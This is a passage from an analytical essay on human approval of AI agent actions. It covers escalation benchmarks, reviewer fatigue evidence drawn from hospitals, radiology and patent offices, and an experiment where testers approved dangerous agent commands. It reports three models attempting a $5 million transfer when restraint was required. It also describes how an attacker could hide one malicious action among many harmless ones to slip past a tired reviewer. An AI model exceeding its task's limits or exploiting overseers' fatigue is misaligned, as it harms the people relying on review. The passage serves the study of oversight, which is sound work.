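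In trials without a note, the kind of work had a large effect on how often models asked questions. Sonnet asked at least one question in 73% of trials on general tool-use tasks but in 11% on coding tasks. The respective figures were 97% and 81% for GPT-5.2, and 50% and 0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Changing the model or giving it a different job could therefore change the number of questions much more than slower replies would.

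### Noticing that there is something to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that only a person can fill, such as an undefined threshold for a "quick" pit stop. A simulated colleague answers relevant questions immediately. In the April results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing, which was still the best result among the four models tested. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14%.

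Those figures are out of date. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 had scored about 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77 on Scale Labs' online leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6.

This progress doesn't mean that newer models are better at judging whether an answer is worth the wait. The benchmark penalises irrelevant questions, but asking a relevant one is always the right choice, because the answer comes at once and the task can't succeed without it. A model that has learned to spot more gaps may well send more questions to a reviewer who takes all night to reply.

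In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back when acting would be a mistake. They built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or conflicting evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

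Agents were no more careful with tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than with tasks that only produce a report. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that changed something and 61.8% of the others. One might expect the first figure to be higher if agents weighed the consequences of errors. In one task that called for restraint, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

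The comparison is rough, since a wrong report can also do a lot of damage, and Liu and colleagues didn't vary the cost of asking. But an agent that underestimates the harm of a mistake, like the one that overlooked the quarterly report, will ask too rarely even when the reviewer responds quickly.

### Training models to weigh the cost

Training can teach a model to escalate when acting has a higher expected cost than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B further on examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of a mistake, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. If the accuracy is 80% and a mistake is ten times as bad as an escalation, acting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 escalations, so the model should escalate. The trained model made almost no wrong choices at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even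 on film recommendations, which were not in its training.

Without the stated accuracy, correct choices fell to about 84% on two of the datasets. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, its choices were correct only 48% to 68% of the time. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise argues that agents need well-calibrated estimates to make good decisions about costs.

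Berant and colleagues trained on a broader choice. Given an ambiguous question, such as how many basketball championships Louisville has won, their assistant could guess between the men's and women's teams, answer for both, or ask which the user meant. Its score was

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words),

with α and β stated in the prompt. If asking would raise expected accuracy by 20 points, it is worthwhile when α is below 20. They generated many conversations at different values of α and β and trained the model on the best ones. It learned to adjust to the stated costs, including values it hadn't seen in training. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, use a related method that rewards accurate answers and penalises each search for outside help.

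You et al. fine-tuned three models by three methods, which cut the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. But when they trained Qwen3-4B with the waiting cost fixed at 0.2, the points lost still fell by 51%, and when they mismatched the stated terms and the correct choices, they fell by 56%, compared with 80% for the full method. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on learning to respond to the waiting cost, and may have come from asking less in general.

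The training also made the models' choices less consistent. You et al. gave the models sets of three conditions with different terms but the same expected score for consulting. Before training, the models' decisions differed within 5% to 10% of the sets, and afterwards within 11% to 31%. When the penalty for waiting was higher than any used in training, two of the three models still did better than before training, but SmolLM3-3B did worse. A model trained on waits of minutes may therefore behave unpredictably when an answer takes all night.

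### Leaving the decision to the software

The software around the model can also decide when to ask. In the trivia task, You and colleagues kept every answer the same and used a simple rule outside the model to choose between the model's answer and the expert's. The rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A version that used only each model's average accuracy, with no estimate for individual questions, did just as well.

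Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found something similar with agents that searched for information using a broken tool. The agents recognised nearly all of the results as useless but mostly went on searching. When the prompt set a penalty of 0.05 points per call, against 1 point for a correct answer, three small models still searched until their last permitted action. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead answered almost every question, whatever it had found. Every model succeeded more often with the broken tool when the software made it answer after five useless results in a row. These agents were using a tool rather than waiting for a person, but penalties for consulting an expert sometimes fail in the same two ways.

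A company could do the same for escalation by logging how long its reviewers take at each hour and having the software compare the expected wait with the likely gain from asking. A cap on questions is simpler, but it doesn't make an agent more sensitive to delay. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang (2026) limited eight models to between one and three questions in customer-service tasks. This cut a measure of the effort demanded of users by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, so many of the questions had evidently helped little.

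## How overloaded reviewers come to approve without checking

However well an agent chooses when to ask, the question is wasted if the reviewer approves it unread. Suppose the engineer has approved sixty harmless deletions since breakfast, and the sixty-first request is for the table behind the quarterly report. She might let it through for any of three reasons:

- habituation: after sixty approvals, she clicks the button automatically;
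- low expectation: dangerous requests are so rare that she reads this one without expecting to find anything wrong;
- lack of time: she would spot the problem if she looked properly, but other requests are waiting and she gives this one five seconds.

Overload, habituation and a low expectation of danger can each lead a reviewer to rubber-stamp requests, or approve them without checking. Habituation and low expectation can make her miss a dangerous request even when she has few to review, so giving her more time would not necessarily help. These two causes are hard to tell apart in a real workplace, because each harmless request adds to the repetition and gives her more evidence that danger is rare.

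### Response times to hospital alarms

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where monitors sound all day and few alarms need a response. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia measured it by filming nurses at work. Their pilot study consisted of 40 video sessions totalling 210 hours, according to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and called for treatment or a consultation. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the pilot covered 5,070 alarms and that nurses responded more slowly after more non-actionable alarms.

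That was in 2015. Two years later, a larger study by the same team did not find the effect. It covered 100 patients, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), a medical news report, says that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Several other things did:

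| | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse with a single patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with a year or more |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if they had not |
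| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

Bonafide and colleagues think that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to mean danger, and respond quickly when it seems likely. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, supports this. Nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, so they were slow mainly when no action was needed. The estimate is rough because there were only 50 such alarms, but it suggests that a slow average response isn't proof of fatigue. Nurses also got slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which could be habituation or ordinary tiredness.

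The effect of alarm volume also looks small in a more recent study. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The study estimates that ten more alarms an hour would add less than a tenth of a second to the high-severity time and about two seconds to the low-severity time. However, confirming an alarm shows only that someone acknowledged it, so a nurse who silenced alarms without looking at the patient would also have fast confirmation times.

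When a nurse ignores an alarm, the patient gets no help, but when the engineer ignores an approval request, the gate keeps the table safe, at least until a time limit runs out. Approving a request without checking it is more like silencing an alarm without looking, which response times can't detect.

### What nurses say about alarms

Nurses themselves describe a much larger problem. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles. In one of them, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review included articles regardless of quality, and most of its findings rest on nurses' self-reports.

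*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. It counted 16 uses of questionnaires to measure alarm fatigue and only six of observation or direct measurement. Some of the publications found more fatigue among experienced staff, while others found less.

A nurse can feel worn out by alarms and still respond to the important ones, so questionnaires may overstate the effect on patients. But questionnaires can also reveal silenced alarms that don't show up in timing data. They are good evidence that constant alarms are unpleasant and that some staff ignore them, but weak evidence of how many dangerous alarms staff miss as a result.

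Removing false alarms may make people respond better. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a series of workshops on alarm settings. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. That is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and the workshops also taught nurses about the alarms themselves. True alarms also nearly doubled, so the share of effective responses might have risen even if the nurses were just as tired of alarms as before.

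### Reminders that doctors have already seen

Software prompts resemble approval requests more than bedside alarms do, because the fastest way to deal with a prompt is to click it away. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Their records system showed them about 1.27 million reminders for recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

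The rate at which clinicians accepted reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so two more would roughly halve it (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

The results for drug warnings are weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a decline. Clinicians who saw more repeated warnings accepted fewer, but after adjustment for other factors, the difference could have been due to chance.

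Ancker and colleagues considered two explanations. Clinicians might have too much information to sort through, or they might gradually stop noticing a prompt they had seen many times. To test the second, they followed six new reminders from the day each one appeared. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, which patients often made unnecessary by getting the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance was also not linked to the number of patients a clinician saw. However, they cite an earlier study in which responses to prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

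The evidence that people habituate to prompts through repetition alone is mixed. There is better evidence that they give less attention to prompts with little new information. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed 88% of repeat reminders if they had dismissed the first one, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. Those dismissals may be reasonable, because the clinicians had already considered the question, but the study couldn't determine which ones were mistakes.

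Timing may also matter. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Programmers probably respond similarly to approval prompts that interrupt other work.

### Why people miss rare dangers

People tend to miss a target more often when it seldom appears. This rare-target effect is better established than alarm fatigue and simpler to test, because researchers can show people the same kind of target at different frequencies and count the misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner did this in 2005 with pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

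Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replied in 2007 that many of these people had seen the target and simply pressed the wrong key. They had 20 volunteers look for tools among other objects. Half of the volunteers could press another key to reverse their previous answer:

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
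|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

If the same is true of approvals, a gate that ran each command a few seconds after the click would let the engineer take back some of her mistakes. But these volunteers took less than three seconds per picture, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would appear among radiologists, who take 30 to 90 seconds per scan.

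In one study, radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a Boston hospital over nine months, keeping cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the department had missed.

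The two settings differed in more than frequency, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. The six radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their answers affected no patient. They did better in the study even though one would expect this knowledge to make them less careful. This is the strongest evidence here for low expectation as a separate cause, because it involves experts doing their real job.

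More time doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only attempt that worked was inserting bursts of pictures in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. This also made people report more targets that weren't there.

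Dangerous requests from agents could be hard for reviewers to catch, since few agent actions are irreversible and most of those are presumably harmless. Any one kind of dangerous request is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An engineer might reliably stop a command that wipes a disk but miss one that sends a password to an outside server, because she has never seen an agent do that.

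It is less clear why rarity has this effect. The usual explanation is that people search less thoroughly, or need more convincing, when they don't expect to find anything. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggest that people's attention drifts. They asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls and, after a quarter of the trials, to say whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets. If that is right, low expectation and habituation are partly one process, in which long runs without a target let attention drift. This explanation is less secure than the effect itself, because the study relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and varied how often the target appeared but not whether people's minds wandered.

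Planted tests may help reviewers keep checking. Airports already project fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor their screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added 50 test targets to 250 ordinary trials and told participants about each one afterward. Participants then missed fewer of the real targets, seemingly because targets felt more common. The benefit mostly applied to targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting fake deletions might make reviewers alert to deletions and little else.

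### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the only large experiment on how well people catch an agent's dangerous requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

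The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In the database example, it was worth waiting up to five hours for a perfect reviewer, and up to 5q hours for one with catch rate q. That limit is 51 minutes for a reviewer who performs like the early testers and 15 minutes for one who performs like testers who had already answered 50 prompts.

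The decline fits habituation to the prompts in that session, but this doesn't explain most of the misses. If all of the testers had done as well as they did early on, they would still have missed about 83% of the commands. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts in earlier work, or expected no danger, or didn't recognise it when they saw it.

The decline could also have causes other than habituation. A tester who has seen 50 safe prompts has more reason to expect the next one to be safe, and may also want to finish. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in their sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was randomized. To separate habituation from low expectation, an experiment would have to show two groups the same number of prompts but a different number of dangerous ones.

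The testers also weren't working on their own code. A programmer whose own files are at risk would surely read more carefully sometimes, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. It could also be too high for some, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being watched. The radiologists had more at stake, because they believed they were reading real patients' scans, and they still missed many cancers that they could see in other circumstances. But they missed 30%, and the testers missed 86%, so low stakes could easily explain a good part of the gap.

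Anthropic also had a product to promote. The article announces that an automated reviewer will replace most approval prompts in Claude Code, and reports that it blocked 89% of the same commands. This gave Anthropic an incentive to choose commands that its software recognises easily and to publish favourable results. The article gives exact counts, and an outside vendor recorded the answers, so I see no reason to doubt that most testers approved the command. I trust the exact rate less until someone without a competing product repeats the experiment with different commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

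### What a 97% approval rate can show

The same article says that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively. On its own, the figure shows very little about whether users check, because harmful requests may be too rare to affect it much. Suppose that one request in a hundred is harmful, and that users refuse 2% of the safe ones, for example because they prefer a different command. A user who catches every harmful request would approve 97.0% of all requests, and one who catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones would approve 97.9%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the two approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

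A careful reviewer of a well-behaved agent should have a high approval rate. Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that people are willing to refuse an agent when they have something to object to. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject it because they want a different feature. To measure rubber-stamping, a company needs requests it already knows are bad, as in the experiment with the testers, or at least a record of whether people opened the details before they approved.

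### A model in which more oversight lets more danger through

If reviewers get worse as they see more requests, sending them everything may be a mistake. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. A guard program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions below a threshold and escalates the rest to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests she has handled so far:

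r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each one. She catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Every escalation therefore makes the reviewer less likely to catch dangerous requests later. Suppose she is about to see her 46th request, where her catch rate is 58%, and ten more will follow. If this one has probability p of being dangerous, showing it to her prevents 0.58p dangerous actions on average. It also lowers her catch rate on each of the next ten by two percentage points. If each of those is dangerous with probability d, that lets through an average of 0.2d more dangerous actions. Showing her the request is worthwhile only if p is greater than about a third of d, so the guard should handle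 anything less suspicious itself.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action under harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions send the reviewer about 44 requests, and she then misses the malicious one 40% of the time, according to the formula. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless ones before she starts to miss anything.

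None of this is evidence that real reviewers behave this way. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, including its slope, its floor and the capacity, and says the result follows from that assumption. Nobody has fitted the curve to data from people. It depends only on the number of requests, so a reviewer never recovers, even after a break. Under the curve, a fresh reviewer also catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. With reviewers like those testers, most of the danger would get through no matter what the guard escalated, and choosing the best threshold would save much less than the table suggests.

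The result also depends on the guard telling risky actions from safe ones reasonably well. If its scores were random, the actions it allowed would be as dangerous as the ones it escalated. Which actions count as dangerous is also partly a matter of opinion. Turan labelled them himself, and when he had a language model label them in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

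The hospital studies partly support the model. In Ancker and colleagues' study, clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they got more of them, but in the larger Philadelphia study the number of recent false alarms made no difference. Sending reviewers fewer harmless requests still makes sense, because it saves them time and makes dangerous requests a larger share of what they see. A company would have to work out how far to go by measuring the effect on its own reviewers.

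### Who decides when nobody checks

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. This distinction describes rubber-stamping well. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss finds out, she chooses. If only the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing. If she finds out with probability E and he does with probability e, he makes the decision with probability (1 − E)e, although she could overrule him at any time.

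An agent that requests approval always has a proposal ready, so e is close to 1. If the engineer properly examines 14 requests in 100, the agent decides the other 86. The approval gate still works, and her name is in the log beside every deletion, but she has passed most of her real authority to the agent. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes of this shift.

The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model isn't being careless, and the engineer may not be either. In the database example, deleting the table unchecked is better on average than leaving it alone, so if the engineer can't check, she does better to approve. But this depends on how likely the table is to be unused, which she may not know without reading the request. The boss in the model also knows when she is uninformed, whereas a reviewer who skims a prompt may believe she has checked it.

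Part of the theory probably doesn't carry over to language models. In the theory, a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder at finding good projects. A language model gains nothing personally from having its proposals accepted, and unless its developer trains it on the approvals, it has no obvious way to learn that nobody is reading the proposals.

The agent may still read too much into an approval. Before asking, it estimates a 10% chance that somebody uses the table. Approval from a perfect reviewer would reduce that to zero. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful requests and never refuses a safe one, approval reduces it only to 8.8%. An agent that takes her approval as confirmation, and then deletes the table's backups as well, is relying on a check that she barely made.

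Rubber-stamping also eliminates the delay. If the engineer spent five seconds on each request instead of two minutes, she could answer 720 an hour instead of 30. A company that judged its approval system by response time would see a large improvement when she stopped reading the requests.

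## How batching and time limits change review

The engineer can save time without reading less carefully if she batches requests, collecting several and deciding them together. Each time she is interrupted, she has to stop her other work, open the log and remember what the agents are doing, whether she then decides one request or several.

Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to regain context each time she sits down, then 1 minute per request, and twenty requests arrive every hour. If she sits down separately for each one, an hour's requests take 20 × 6 = 120 minutes, so the queue keeps growing. If she sits down once an hour, they take 5 + 20 = 25 minutes. But each request then waits an average of 30 minutes for the sitting to start, and about another 15½ minutes for an answer while she regains context, handles older requests and reviews it.

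| Time between sittings | Her time per hour | Average wait before the sitting | Average total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 25.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 45.5 minutes |
| 2 hours | 22.5 minutes | 60 minutes | 85.5 minutes |

Fairly small batches provide most of the time savings. Reviewing every hour instead of every 15 minutes saves the reviewer 15 minutes per hour but triples the delay. Reviewing every two hours saves only another 2½ minutes per hour and nearly doubles the delay again.

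Batching works badly when an agent stops after each request and waits for a response. The agent can add only one request to each review session, so a job with four requests needs four sessions. Questions that the agent can foresee are easier to group together. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, six of the twelve participants wanted the web-browsing agent to ask more clarifying questions, and two of those six wanted the questions together in one interruption.

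A button that approves the whole batch creates another problem, because approving everything can be better than refusing everything even when the engineer knows that one request is harmful but not which. With the values from the database example, nineteen safe deletions gain 190 and one harmful deletion loses 50, so approving all twenty gains 140. Refusing all twenty is better only when at least four are harmful. The engineer therefore needs to be able to refuse single items, and to do that she has to read them one at a time, despite the habituation that a long run of harmless requests may cause.

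### Work that depends on an unapproved step

An agent that makes non-blocking requests keeps working while a batch builds up, and some of that work may depend on the answer. Suppose the agent asks to delete an old customer table and, while it waits, rewrites reports to use the new one. If the engineer refuses, the agent has to change the reports back.

If undoing the work takes as long as doing it, carrying on saves time on average whenever the chance of refusal is below 50%. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of individual requests, so an agent that considered only speed would nearly always carry on.

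This also changes the engineer's decision. When nothing else depended on a table, she should have approved its deletion only if it was more than 83% likely to be unused. Now suppose that refusing is worth −20 instead of 0, because the reports would have to be changed back. She should then approve the deletion if the table is more than 50% likely to be unused. She is right to count the repairs because they are still to come, unlike money already spent. The agent's extra work has made refusing a worse option, even though the table is just as likely to be in use as before.

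The size of this effect in practice is unclear, since it depends on how much later work relies on each request and how easily the agent can undo that work. Four of the twelve participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to return to the step with the error, change it and continue from there, which would at least preserve the work done before the error.

Designers can also make refusals easier to carry out. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favour reversible actions such as drafts, dry runs and moving files to a recycle bin. If the agent wrote its new reports as drafts and left the originals alone, a reviewer who refused them would only have to discard the drafts.

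### Approving a plan in advance

Each request in a batch is still for a particular action, but when the engineer approves a plan, she agrees to actions that the agent hasn't fully worked out yet.

For instance, before going home, a reviewer might approve a plan to delete every table that nobody has read for 60 days. The agent then doesn't need an answer from her at 2 a.m. But the quarterly report reads its table only about every 90 days. If it last did so 70 days ago, the agent follows the plan exactly by deleting the table. If the agent had asked about that table by name, she might have recognised it.

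Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls the general problem the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can make mistakes when it turns a goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* accordingly treats previewing a plan and confirming a step as separate safeguards. A preview shows the intended work before anything consequential happens, while a confirmation stops the agent at a step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

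Experienced developers who oversee coding agents often treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

### Why users reject more plans than single requests

Anthropic reports that people using Claude Code reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests. Part of the gap may arise because a plan gives people more to object to, though they might also check plans more carefully.

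Suppose a user objects to 3% of steps, whether they appear alone or in a plan, and that each objection is independent of the others. The chance that she objects to something in a plan of n steps is

1 − 0.97ⁿ.

For a plan with 16 steps this is about 39%, so the whole difference could arise even if nobody reads plans more carefully than commands. The calculation doesn't show that people give both the same attention, because real objections aren't independent and many plans are probably shorter. But it does show that the two percentages aren't enough to tell whether people read plans more carefully.

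Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, so the catch rate is a better measure. However, Anthropic has tested it only for single requests. A fair comparison would show some testers the same dangerous command inside a plan. It would also have to include dangers that appear only when the agent carries out a plan that looked harmless, since plan review cannot catch those.

### Experiments on plans and whole runs

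Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at correcting problematic actions by as much once the actions were visible.

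Plans seem better at preventing trouble than at helping people deal with it. Interviews and comments suggest that whether participants intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for their judgement. A company that approves plans would probably still want a separate confirmation for the few steps that could do serious damage. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the study didn't test a reviewer who returns hours later.

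In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed. The researchers note that many assumptions like this arise at points that nobody can predict while planning.

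Their other two studies tested review after the work was finished, when a person judges the whole run at once. In the second, twelve people saw summaries of runs in three formats. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks also differed between formats, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a reviewer might approve a bad plan for the same reason.

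The third study gave twelve new participants both the ordinary record of a run and an improved display built around the list of requirements and assumptions:

| | Ordinary record | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Half of the answers were wrong, 24 for each display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of them with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary record. With the improved display, participants were slightly faster but caught no more errors, and they were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. With only twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

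### Patent examiners with less time

A company may also limit how long its reviewers spend on each decision. Patent offices have done this for decades and kept records of the results.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied more than a million US applications decided between 2002 and 2012. When an examiner moves up a pay grade, the Patent Office usually cuts her time per application by 10 to 15%. Other pay rises leave the time unchanged, and supervisors mostly assign applications at random. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers, which let them separate the effect of less time from the effect of more experience.

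From the lowest to the highest examiner grade compared, the time allowed fell by about half and the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious, which takes a lot of searching to establish. After examiners were promoted to grades with less time, the inventors whose applications they granted were less likely to also win patents in Europe and Japan. This suggests that some of the extra patents were weak, although foreign patent offices can make mistakes too.

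Less time led to more grants, and not just to more errors of both kinds, because patent law makes granting easier than refusing. An examiner has to grant a patent unless she can state a reason for refusing it, and granting one requires almost no justification. An approval gate has the opposite default, since it blocks the action until someone approves it. But an engineer can approve with one click, while refusing often means telling the agent what to do instead. If time pressure pushes reviewers towards the answer that takes less effort, it will push engineers towards approval too. Requiring a short written reason for approving a high-stakes action might reverse this, though reviewers might paste in the same reason every time.

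A critic of giving examiners more time, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), thought it irrational to expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000 and complained that legal challenges ignore the presumption that a patent is valid. These objections to the remedy don't cast doubt on the finding that examiners with less time grant more patents.

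### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The evidence on drug approvals is more disputed. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has aimed to decide most applications by a deadline. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a new "black box" warning, the most prominent kind of safety label.

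The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the figures. One of its officials also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse.

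Carpenter then corrected the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes how he admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many as well:

| Drugs with a serious safety problem | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Revised figures | 15% | 5% |

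The revised percentages correspond to about 13 of 88 drugs and 11 of 226, so a few missing warnings could noticeably change the comparison. These counts also imply that only 28% of the drugs won approval near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA official's "vast majority". The two sides probably classified approval dates differently.

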